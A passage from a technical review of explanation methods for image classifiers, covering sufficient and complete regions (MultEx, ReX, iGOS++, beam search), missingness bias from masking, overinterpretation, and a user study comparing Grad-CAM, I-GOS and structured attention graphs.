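4. Crop, rotate and recolour the result at random, and run the network on it.
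5. Adjust the weights and the budget to reduce the squared difference from the recorded output, plus a penalty of $2\alpha$. Repeat 2,000 times.

With a budget of 0.25, equal weights give a mask of 0.25 everywhere. If a quarter of the pixels share all the weight equally, their mask values are 1 and the rest are 0. Giving more of the budget to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the final masks are close to on-off shapes. Processing a picture takes about 40 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 5060 graphics card.

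Trędowicz and colleagues report no scores for Grad-CAM, so iGOS++ is the closest available comparison. When they kept the top 20% of pixels instead of the top 10%, SEAMS's lead over iGOS++ in average confidence on the transformer ViT-B/16 narrowed to 80% against 68%. But when they removed the hottest pixels first, SEAMS did worse, scoring 39.7 against 27.4, where lower is better. One would expect this if pictures contain more than one sufficient region, because SEAMS needs to find only one of them and removing it leaves the others in place, whereas iGOS++ also optimises for deletion.

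The pictures of repeated objects from Trędowicz and colleagues show the same omission. Given a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few, because these are enough. They reasonably call this a consequence of the goal of finding a sufficient region rather than a failure. But a method with this goal can leave out even more of the alternatives than an ordinary heatmap.

They also compared masks from ViT-S/16, a small transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny. For class confidence, the overlap between the two masks averaged only 0.4% of their combined area. They take this as a sign that the networks rely on different evidence. But on the ten pictures with reported mask sizes, the masks covered only 1.7% and 1.2% of the picture. Two unrelated masks of those sizes would overlap on about 0.7% of their combined area, so exact overlap is too strict a test for such small masks. Before the masks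 were rounded to on-off shapes, their correlation was 0.39, so they tended to highlight the same general areas.

A later test in the same paper gave a different result. For 100 photographs, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels from each network's mask and ran both networks on them.

| Pixels kept | Confidence of ViT-S/16 | Confidence of ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16's mask | 58.8% | 53.6% |
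| ConvNeXt-Tiny's mask | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

The transformer did about as well with ConvNeXt-Tiny's pixels as with its own. Two networks can therefore have different masks even if each can recognise the image from the other's pixels, because the searches found different sufficient regions. The random pixels did well because the fill estimates missing pixels from their neighbours, so evenly scattered pixels partly rebuild the picture. The masks do have an advantage, but it is smaller than the confidences alone suggest.

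### From one picture to a whole class

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) combines sufficient regions from many pictures into a list of rules, such as "head and wing" for a bird. The rules describe what a network generally needs to recognise a class, which comparing networks picture by picture doesn't show.

The system first divides each picture into irregular segments that follow its colours and edges. A beam search then finds as many minimal sufficient regions as it can, with the rest of the picture blurred. To name the parts in each region, the system finds a similar picture that people have already labelled, matches the segments between the two and copies the labels. For cars and birds, people had to label only 15% of the pictures.

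Finally, a greedy search picks the combination of parts that is sufficient in the most pictures, sets those pictures aside and repeats on the rest. Rathore and Tadepalli build the list of combinations from 70% of the pictures and check how many of the other 30% it covers. They make separate lists for ResNet50, DenseNet and VGG19 on the same class of albatross, so a reader can compare which parts are sufficient for each network.

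The segment labels are a weak point, since the system got only 84.28% of them right on 158 ImageNet classes. If errors were independent, all the labels in a region of three segments would be right only about 60% of the time. Rathore and Tadepalli also point out that the same rule may hold for several classes, so "head and wing" can be enough for the network to predict "albatross" without explaining why it didn't predict "gull".

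The greedy search also hides alternatives. Suppose the head is sufficient in seven of ten bird pictures, and the wing and tail together are sufficient in six, including the three where the head is not. The search picks the head first, so the coverage chart shows 70% for the head. It shows only 30% for the wing and tail, although they are sufficient in 60%, because the three pictures where either region is sufficient are counted only for the head.

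## The tennis racket recognised from a player's shorts

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reran the earlier beam search to compare it with their own tool, later named MultEx. ResNet-50 classifies one of their pictures, of a tennis player, as "racket". MultEx found three regions that are each enough to produce this label when the rest of the photograph is hidden. Two of them overlap the racket, and the third is part of the player's shorts. ResNet-50's confidence is slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either racket region (about 0.23). The first version of the paper used VGG19 and also found one region on the racket and another on the shorts.

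Someone who saw only a racket region would conclude that the network recognises rackets, and would not expect it to answer "racket" for a player with empty hands. Seeing only the shorts might lead them to dismiss the network, although it can also use the racket. The network probably responds to the shorts because many training photographs of rackets include a player, which would make the shorts a shortcut, like the printed letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. But the test that exposed the letters could miss the shorts, because covering the shorts leaves the racket in view, and the racket is enough for the answer.

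### Causal responsibility

MultEx starts by ranking pixels by their causal responsibility. The idea comes from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define what caused a particular event. A pixel is a cause of the classifier's answer if there is a group of other pixels for which two things hold. Hiding any or all of the group leaves the answer unchanged, but hiding the whole group and the pixel changes it. If the smallest such group has $k$ pixels, the pixel's responsibility is

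$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the room with two reading lamps, the fuse has a responsibility of 1, because the light goes out without it. Each lamp has a responsibility of 1/2, because removing it matters only once the other lamp is gone. The lamp without a dimmer therefore gets as much credit as the other one, whereas it got none when we tested the lamps with small adjustments.

The five-patch classifier has the sufficient regions {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}. Patches A, D and E each have a responsibility of 1/2. B and C each have 1/3, because hiding one of them changes the classification only when the other and either D or E are hidden too.

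*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines a pixel's responsibility differently, as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient region that contains it. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), the smallest sufficient set has five parts, so each part has a responsibility of 1/5. All five patches in the earlier example get 1/2 by this definition. The older definition depends on how many other patches must be removed before a patch matters, and the newer one on how many others must be present for it to be sufficient. Neither number shows which patches together form a sufficient region, so MultEx needs a separate step to find the regions.

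Exact responsibilities would take far too many runs of the classifier. A tool called ReX estimates them as follows:

1. Split the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of rectangles, with the others black. Apart from the whole picture, there are 14 combinations.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on the combinations that kept the answer.
4. Take the smallest of those combinations and split each of its rectangles into four in turn, leaving the rest of the combination visible. Repeat from step 2.
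5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Share each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
7. Start again with new random rectangles, 20 times by default, and average the results.

By default, each pass follows only one combination at a time, so it can drop an alternative region early. Alternatives still appear in the final ranking because different rectangles lead to different regions. On a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the ranking soon had two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 passes, the rear tyre dominated and the other peak had faded, though a search could still find it. Averaging therefore favours whichever region the passes find most often.

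MultEx then looks for separate regions in the ranking:

1. Place a small circle at a random spot and run the classifier on only the pixels inside it.
2. If the answer is wrong, enlarge the circle a fixed number of times.
3. If the answer is still wrong, return the circle to its original size and move it a random step, favouring spots with a high average responsibility. Try again.
4. Once the answer is right, remove pixels that it doesn't depend on.
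5. Do this with ten circles, then drop the regions that overlap most until the remaining ones are separate.

This method needs only the classifier's top answer, not gradients or a fixed grid, so it would work on a commercial system that returns nothing else. Unlike beam search, it can also find regions that lie entirely in cold parts of the heatmap, because a circle can start anywhere. Regions made of distant pieces are harder to find, because the circle has to grow over everything between them.

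### Rankings with several peaks

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* includes a photograph of a starfish for which the ReX ranking has four peaks. Each peak gave a different region sufficient for "starfish". The ranking had an excellent insertion score, 0.97 of the confidence on the whole picture, but a mediocre deletion score of 0.32. The ranking for a picture of a bison had only one peak and a deletion score of 0.1.

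The paper rightly concludes that a high deletion score doesn't mean a poor heatmap when a picture has several sufficient regions. Its further claim, that a heatmap can get a low score only by destroying the information about the other regions, is too strong. In the earlier four-patch example, the order A, C, B, D beat A, B, C, D on deletion, and a method could produce that order because it had found both regions. Deletion penalises listing one whole region after another, which is the order a reader would find most useful.

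The same paper measured how much of a picture each method has to reveal, hottest pixels first, before the classifier gives its original answer. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, Grad-CAM needed 4.9% of the picture on average and ReX 3.3%. With ConvNeXt-Large, a newer convolutional network, they needed 3.4% and 2.9%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are good at finding one sufficient region on these networks, at least by this test, which ignores confidence. But on the transformer ViT-B/32, Grad-CAM needed 62.8% and ReX only 16.9%. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds per picture, including the search for a region, and ReX took about 6.

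### What counts as sufficient

MultEx and the earlier beam search define a sufficient region differently. MultEx uses a label test, which requires the classifier's top answer on the region to be the same as on the whole picture. The beam search uses the 90% test, which depends only on confidence in the original class.

Either test can accept a region that the other rejects. The numbers below are invented.

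| Visible part | Confidence in "racket" | Highest confidence in another class | Label test | 90% test (at least 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.40 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Hand and handle | 0.38 | 0.50 | fails | passes |
| Shorts | 0.25 | 0.10 | passes | fails |

Chockler and colleagues call the 90% test too permissive because of regions like the hand and handle. The published definition in *One Explanation is Not Enough* allows such regions, but they were as rare on ViT-B/32 as on ResNet50. The original class was still the top answer in 97% of the ImageNet cases that Chockler and colleagues tabulate for ViT-B/32 at the 90% threshold.

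Their most striking figures come from runs with the threshold removed. In these runs on ViT-B/32, the original class was the top answer in only about 2% of cases, and for one region it ranked 315th. A test of sufficiency that gave these results would be seriously flawed, but the test Shitole and colleagues proposed includes the threshold.

They also call any confidence threshold arbitrary and prefer the model's "best guess". A 90% cut-off is a choice, but the label test also has an implicit threshold, the confidence of the strongest rival class. With 1,000 classes, the top answer can in principle have a confidence barely above 0.001. The outcome also depends on which classes the network has. If it had a class for shorts, the player's shorts would probably fail the test, even if they activated the features for "racket" as strongly as before.

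In the tennis photograph, the racket regions would pass the 90% test only if ResNet-50's confidence on the whole photograph was at most about 0.26, and the shorts only if it was at most about 0.28. If the confidence was higher than 0.28, the shorts are enough to produce the label "racket" but not to explain the network's level of confidence. Neither test shows whether a patch of cloth is real evidence for a racket.

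### How far the test changes the count

On VGG19, MultEx with the label test found more than one separate region in 96% of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 17% for the beam search. MultEx most often found exactly two. The first version of the paper reported that MultEx found multiple regions in seven times as many pictures as the beam search, but both tools ran without a graphics card and had only 10 minutes per picture. The beam search failed to finish within that limit on almost half the pictures, which inflated MultEx's lead.

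A fairer comparison requires MultEx to reach 90% of the original confidence as well as pass the label test. Chockler and colleagues did this for ResNet50, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Large on three collections: ImageNet, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ECSSD, a set of 1,000 photographs of complex scenes. MultEx kept its lead on ResNet50. For the other two networks, the table gives the percentage of pictures with more than one separate region, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

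| Network and pictures | MultEx, label test only | MultEx, label and 90% | Beam search, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 31% | 5% | 10% |
| ViT-B/32, VOC | 15% | 3% | 21% |
| ViT-B/32, ECSSD | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, VOC | 91% | 13% | 20% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, ECSSD | 92% | 18% | 29% |

At 90%, the older beam search was ahead of MultEx in all six rows, which the paper's main text doesn't reflect. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the two tools are nearly equal on ViT-B/32 after excluding the beam search regions where another class ranked first. Those exclusions can't explain the gap in the VOC row, where the beam search found several regions in 311 pictures and MultEx in 40, but another class ranked first in only 115 cases.

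The number of sufficient regions found depends more on the test than on the search method. On ConvNeXt-Large, nearly every ImageNet picture has several regions that keep the label. When the regions must also keep the confidence, MultEx finds several in only about one picture in eight. Chockler and colleagues conclude that this network needs few pixels to choose a class but many to be confident about it. This fits Jiang and colleagues' description of a smaller ConvNeXt as compositional. Any claim that most pictures have several sufficient regions therefore needs to specify both the test and the network.

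### Why every search is approximate

Checking whether even a single region is minimal can be hard. Unless the classifier is monotonic, proving that a region is minimal can require ruling out every smaller part, and a region of 20 patches has about a million. Disproving it takes only one smaller part that also works. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* proves that checking minimality is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

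Knowing one sufficient region doesn't make the next one easier to find. Chockler and colleagues prove this by taking a sufficient region for the same class from another photograph and attaching it to a picture. The combined picture has one known region, but finding a different one still means searching the original picture from scratch.

There can also be too many regions to list. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels in a picture are green. If the whole picture is green, any half of its pixels is a minimal sufficient region. They prove that no picture of the same size can have more minimal regions than this, but for a grid of 49 patches the limit is about 63 trillion. Even with a full list, finding the largest group of regions that don't overlap is a hard problem. Reported counts therefore cover only the regions that a particular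 search found.

### Complete regions

Kelly and Chockler add a third kind of region, the complete region, which is both sufficient and necessary. The classifier gives its original answer when given only this region, and a different answer when only this region is hidden. No smaller part of the region meets both conditions.

In the five-patch example, {A,B,D} is complete because it contains the sufficient pair {A,B}, and hiding it leaves only C and E, which aren't enough. The ideal iGOS++ mask for this classifier was either {A,B,D} or {A,B,E}, which is also complete. iGOS++ optimises deletion and insertion together, which is why its ideal masks here are complete.

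A complete region would have been a better warning about the tennis photograph than a single sufficient region. If ResNet-50 is monotonic on this picture, a complete region must include part of every sufficient region, and therefore at least some of the shorts. It still wouldn't show that the shorts are enough without the racket.

To find a complete region, Kelly and Chockler copy pixels one by one, in order of responsibility, onto a black picture and black out the same pixels in the original. They stop when the network gives its original answer for the copied pixels with enough confidence and no longer gives it for the partly blacked-out original. The network's new answer for that partly blacked-out picture can show what the region contributed. With the complete region hidden, ResNet50 changed its answer for a colobus monkey to "guenon", another monkey. The hidden pixels included the muzzle,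 so the network seems to have used it to tell the two kinds apart.

They then add "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches that of the whole picture. For the washbasin that ResNet50 classified with a confidence of 0.6, the complete region alone gave 0.757. The adjustment pixels lowered this to 0.6, and together with the region they covered 82% of the picture. Parts of the photograph were reducing the network's confidence, and a heatmap that sets negative values to zero would not show them.

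Kelly and Chockler compared three networks, requiring at least the confidence each network had on the whole picture. ResNet50 generally had the smallest sufficient and complete regions. Swin-T's sufficient regions were also small, but its complete ones were larger. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, needed more pixels for sufficiency but the fewest for adjustment. With an Nvidia A100 graphics card, finding all these regions took about 6 seconds per picture for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 for Swin-T.

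The same procedure applied to Grad-CAM's rankings gave sufficient regions that averaged about 2,560 pixels, or 5% of the picture, on ResNet50. On Swin-T they averaged about 30,500 pixels, or 61%, although these large regions were close to being complete. ReX averaged about 4% over the three networks. Matching the original confidence exactly took 53% of the picture with ReX's ranking and 59% with Grad-CAM's, so a tiny sufficient region does not show that the rest of the picture had no effect.

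### Use on medical pictures

A sufficient region is less helpful when a classifier finds nothing. If it answers "no tumour" for a brain scan, there may be no particular part of the scan that produced the answer. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small change to the scan that would make the classifier answer "tumour".

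The method takes a healthy-looking scan and finds the most similar scan that the classifier has labelled "tumour". It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan, step by step, towards the values in the other scan's sufficient or complete region until the classifier's answer changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle. One scan in the paper does contain a tumour that the classifier missed, and a small edit was enough to change the answer.

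Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. They measured the size of each change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people and is 0 for identical ones. Using complete regions, the method changed the answer for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48. At small distances it did better than two methods that use a separate image generator. When larger changes were allowed, the generators changed the answer for more of the skin pictures, but often by replacing much of the original. The team has not yet tested whether doctors find the edited pictures useful.

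They also report that multiple sufficient regions "do not occur" in these two collections. This is plausible for a tumour or a skin lesion, which usually has one location, though an approximate search may have missed some regions. Chest X-rays may be different, since the networks Sourget and colleagues tested could often make a diagnosis with the lungs blacked out.

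## Are the missed regions evidence or products of masking?

All these searches run a classifier on pictures that are mostly black or blurred. A region of ten patches leaves about 80% of the picture hidden. Networks like VGG-Net were not trained on such pictures, so their confidence on them may be weak evidence of how they classified the whole photograph. If so, the extra goldfinch regions could be accidents of masking, and the heatmaps would be correct not to highlight them.

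### What a black fill does to the answer

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much masking disturbs a classifier. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each picture black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the photograph. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first, so lost evidence can't fully explain the changes. They call this distortion missingness bias.

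The researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A transformer can run on any subset of a picture's patches, so they could leave patches out instead of painting over them. ViT-S usually kept its original answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing.

Missingness bias mostly makes sufficient regions harder for the searches to find. To count as sufficient, a goldfinch region has to keep 90% of the original confidence in "goldfinch" while the black squares push the network towards "crossword puzzle". A black fill should therefore make the searches miss more sufficient regions than it creates.

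Masking can still create some sufficient regions when the fill favours the class in question. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, its answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Many regions of a healthy scan might pass a sufficiency test on this network simply because the black fill pushes it towards "healthy".

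The beam search may also find some regions by chance, because it tries many combinations of patches and keeps those that the classifier scores most confidently. Running the same search for a class that isn't in the picture would be one way to check. If the search could often find ten patches of a goldfinch photograph that the classifier confidently labels "lemon", passing the sufficiency test would mean little.

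### Confident answers from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, show what a search can find when the region may have any shape. They look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence above a fixed threshold. The other pixels get the average colour of the collection. The search works backwards:

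1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and find the one whose loss lowers the confidence least.
2. Remove that pixel for good. Repeat until no pixels are left.
3. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

This takes about 525,000 runs for a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. An ImageNet picture would need about 4 billion runs, so for ImageNet the researchers used gradients to remove 100 pixels at a time.

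On CIFAR-10, with a confidence threshold of 99%, the average subset was 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, depending on the network. These 22 to 26 pixels look like random specks to a person. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to reach 90% confidence. Its subset for a pizza lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and its subset for a traffic light lay in the sky.

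Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with many of the pixels masked. The participants were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on whole pictures. The networks, which had been trained only on whole pictures, were as accurate on the 5% subsets as on the originals, and slightly more confident. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class where a person sees nothing meaningful.

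On ImageNet the subsets cluster along the edges of the picture, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. This conclusion is shaky because the location of the subsets depends partly on the search method. When they ran the faster, gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, it also produced subsets near the edges, but the original search did not, even though both kinds of subset are sufficient.

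### Is the signal in the data?

Carter and colleagues argue that overinterpretation is not only a masking effect. They think the specks are real statistical signals in both the training and test pictures, so the fault lies partly in the data. To test this, they kept only 5% of the pixels in every picture and trained new networks on the result. Because these networks were trained only on masked pictures, masked test pictures resemble their training data. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures masked in the same way.

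| Pixels kept | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5%, chosen by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5%, chosen by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on 51 pixels is almost as high as on the whole picture, but it depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, so it is weaker support for their argument than it first appears. A new ResNet20 reaches 94.9% on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, but only 92.5% on whole pictures. Fifty-one pixels can't contain more of the object than the whole picture does, so the choice of pixels must be helping. The ResNet18 processed each whole picture, including the test pictures, and kept the pixels that best supported its own prediction. The new network can probably infer that prediction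 from the selection.

The random pixels are better evidence because their selection didn't depend on the image. Accuracy on them was still about five times that of guessing. So 5% of the pixels do carry information about the class, but accuracy on the selected subsets overstates how much.

The networks' mistakes provide a better argument for Carter and colleagues. The subsets were consistently smaller for pictures that the networks misclassified, even though confidence was lower on those pictures, which should have made the subsets larger. If masking alone produced the small subsets, there would be no obvious reason for their size to depend on whether the network classified the whole picture correctly.

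But the subsets hardly work on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different starting point, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns different ones. Another possible explanation is that the search found quirks in how one network responds to specks.

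### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost on masked ImageNet pictures comes from missing information and how much from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but new ResNet-50s trained on the masked pictures reached 63.53%. So about 13 points of the 76-point fall reflect lost information, and the other 63 come from the network's unfamiliarity with masked pictures.

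This is a serious warning about any score that relies on masking, but it doesn't show that small regions are sufficient. Random pixels are spread over the whole picture and give a rough impression of everything in it, whereas a region of ten patches may show only a wing.

The retrained network is also a different network, so it may learn to use a wing that the original ignored. Retraining can therefore show that a region contains evidence for the class, but not that the original classifier used this evidence.

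### Black, blur and other fills

*One Explanation is Not Enough* found small sufficient regions in more pictures when the masked areas were filled with a blur than with black. Shitole and colleagues attribute this to false edges, an explanation that fits the "crossword puzzle" answers well. But a blur also preserves part of the picture, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what some fully blurred pictures showed. When they filled masked areas with a blur, the bias in ResNet-50 shrank but didn't disappear.

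In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the I-GOS team responds to this concern by blurring heavily and checking that the classifier's confidence on the fully blurred image is close to zero. They note that some earlier work hadn't blurred enough. A fill that passes this check can't produce the classification by itself, but it could still help a region reach the confidence threshold.

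Suppose the rival class always scores 8, a region adds 8 to the goldfinch score, and the blurred surroundings add 3. The blur alone gives "goldfinch" a confidence of 0.007, so it passes the check. With the region added, confidence rises to 0.95 on the blur but only 0.50 on black, where the surroundings add nothing. Whether the region counts as sufficient therefore depends on the fill, even though the blur passes the check.

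Requiring the same region to pass the test with several fills is a better safeguard. Running a new search for each fill is not enough. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX, the tool behind MultEx, on a photograph of an ibex with four different fills. Each time, ReX found a region that the network EfficientNet-V2 classified as "ibex", but none of these regions contained any part of the animal.

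Across three networks and three image datasets, the regions found with different fills had average overlaps between 0.56 and 0.78, where 1 means identical. ReX splits images at random, so some of the disagreement may come from its search rather than the fills. No fill was consistently best.

Chanchal and colleagues also pasted each region onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other things. On a plain background, a network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes, so a little evidence is enough to decide the top answer. This gives reason to doubt results like the tennis player's shorts, which passed only a label test. On the photographs, even the best regions kept their label only about 20% of the time, but this test is harsh because each photograph contains an object of its own.

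An alternative to filling in hidden pixels is to switch off the parts of the network that respond only to them. The resulting regions usually survived better on plain backgrounds and overlapped little with the regions found using fills, with average overlaps of at most 0.47. These results don't show which regions the network relied on for the whole picture, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for blocks of switched-off responses, just as it doesn't prepare one for fills.

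### Why coarse patches help

The regions found by Shitole and colleagues are less open to the objection than Carter and colleagues' specks. Each of Shitole and colleagues' patches covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard picture, enough to show a beak or part of a wing, and a search over 49 patches has far fewer ways to form an accidental pattern than one over 89,401 pixels. But a mostly black picture is still unfamiliar to the network, even with coarse patches. Jain and colleagues found missingness bias in ResNet-50 at this same patch size, and it weakened only with very large patches.

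Coarser evidence also seems to transfer better between networks. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, VGG19's iGOS++ heatmaps worked almost as well on ResNet-50, whereas the specks usually failed on other networks. The two measures differ, and iGOS++ used a smoothness penalty and a blurred fill. Still, the contrast suggests that compact regions contain evidence other networks can also use, while the specks are mostly specific to the network they were selected for.

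### Generated fills and networks that tolerate gaps

An image generator can fill hidden parts with realistic content instead of black squares. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) did this in *Inpainting Insights* for LIME, a method that hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. They report more realistic pictures and better explanations. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical uses, such as replacing a lesion with healthy tissue.

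Generated fills suit tests of necessity better than tests of sufficiency. When a test of necessity removes a lesion from a scan, the gap is small and the rest of the scan guides the generator. A test of whether a goldfinch's head is sufficient would keep only the head, so the generator would have to fill in most of the picture. A realistic fill would include the rest of the goldfinch, which is the evidence the test is supposed to remove.

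*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) has a related limit. It scores heatmaps by replacing their hottest patches with content generated for the classifier's second-choice class. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds a new object of that class. Keeping only a ten-patch region would leave about 80% of the image to fill, which is over that limit.

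The other approach is to use a network that still works when parts of the image are missing. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. Carter and colleagues randomly dropped 20% of the pixels in both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew, and ResNet20's accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. They think the missing pixels disrupt misleading signals. The original subsets may also have been so small partly because the networks hadn't been trained on images with missing pixels.

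Sridhar and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add one linear layer after it, which corrects the class scores for masked pictures. They train this layer to reproduce the network's output for the whole picture. On medical data, the layer often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or modifying a transformer to ignore hidden patches, though retraining did best on the brain scans.

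This suggests that much of the bias is a fairly regular shift in the scores, which a search could correct before applying the 90% test. But the layer has about a million weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it could easily overfit. Correcting the scores also can't show which parts of the whole picture the network relied on.

### What this means for I-GOS and Grad-CAM

The objection applies directly to I-GOS because it scores every mask by the classifier's confidence on a partly blurred picture. Jain and colleagues tested its predecessor, Fong and Vedaldi's Mask method, on ResNet-50 and found that removing the patches Mask ranked highest changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random patches. This result probably overstates the problem for I-GOS, because they both made and tested the masks with a black fill. I-GOS uses a blurred fill and added noise, which should reduce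 the problem.

The same question applies to the deletion and insertion scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, with random noise on a deletion-type test. It found that the classifier's confidence falls both because information is lost and because the altered images look unnatural. A good deletion score can therefore partly reflect how unnatural the fill makes the image.

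In tests by Hooker and colleagues, plain gradients and integrated gradients seemed to identify important pixels when the network was not retrained. But when they trained new networks on the masked pictures, removing those pixels lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. I-GOS uses integrated gradients only to guide its search, so this is not direct evidence about its heatmaps.

The retraining test is also a poor way to judge a heatmap when an image has alternative regions. If an image has two sufficient regions and the heatmap marks only one, a retrained network can learn to use the other. Accuracy may then stay high until both regions are removed, even if the original network relied on the marked one.

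Grad-CAM largely avoids the masking problem because it computes its heatmaps only from the whole picture. The problem returns when researchers evaluate those heatmaps by hiding pixels. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM among the best methods. The paper's own method did about as well after its heatmaps were smoothed, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that such tests favour blurry heatmaps. Grad-CAM's good result may therefore owe more to its coarse grid than to finding the right evidence.

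## Can people predict the classifier from its heatmap?

Someone who understands how a classifier uses a picture should be able to predict what it will do when part of the picture is hidden. Shitole and colleagues tested this by asking people which of two partly blurred versions of a photograph the classifier would label with higher confidence. Doubts about masking matter less here, because the classifier's output on the blurred versions determines the right answer. But the test does not show whether people understand how the classifier labeled the whole photograph.

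### The test with blurred pictures

The participants were 60 engineering students, aged 18 to 30, at the researchers' own university. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. One group used Grad-CAM heatmaps, one used I-GOS heatmaps and one used the structured attention graph, the diagram of several sufficient regions and their smaller parts. After a tutorial, each student answered ten questions, which all followed the same steps:

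1. Look at a photograph, the class VGG-Net gave it, and two versions with different areas blurred.
2. Choose the version likely to get the higher confidence in that class.
3. Look at the same photograph and versions again, now with the heatmap or graph.
4. Choose again, and rate how sure the choice is from 0 to 100.

Neither version appeared in the graph, so students could not read either version's confidence from it. Guessing would average 5 right answers out of 10.

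| Explanation | Mean score out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.70 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.03 |

In the first version of the paper, unpaired t-tests comparing the graph with each heatmap gave p-values below 0.0001. With about 20 students per group, the heatmap averages have a margin of error of roughly half a point, so neither average is clearly better than guessing.

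The students with heatmaps probably weren't guessing, however. Their scores varied less than coin tosses would, which would have a standard deviation of 1.58. If they all saw the same ten questions, this suggests that they tended to choose the same answers, about half of which were wrong. Scores with the graph varied more than they would if every student had the same 86% chance of answering each question correctly, so some students probably used the graph much better than others.

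Students with heatmaps were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Those with the graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which in practice helps people decide when to check further.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the team's later account, also compares the results with the answers students gave before seeing any explanation. The graph raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. Both heatmaps lowered it slightly, but not significantly. The team suggests that the heatmaps may have drawn students' attention to a single explanation.

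This could happen with the five-patch classifier, whose sufficient regions are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}. Suppose one version of a picture shows A and D, and the other shows C, D and E. An I-GOS heatmap that is hot on A and D suggests that the classifier will be more confident in the first version. But its confidence is 0.047 for the first version and 0.953 for the second, which contains {D,E}.

### What the graph and the highlighting contributed

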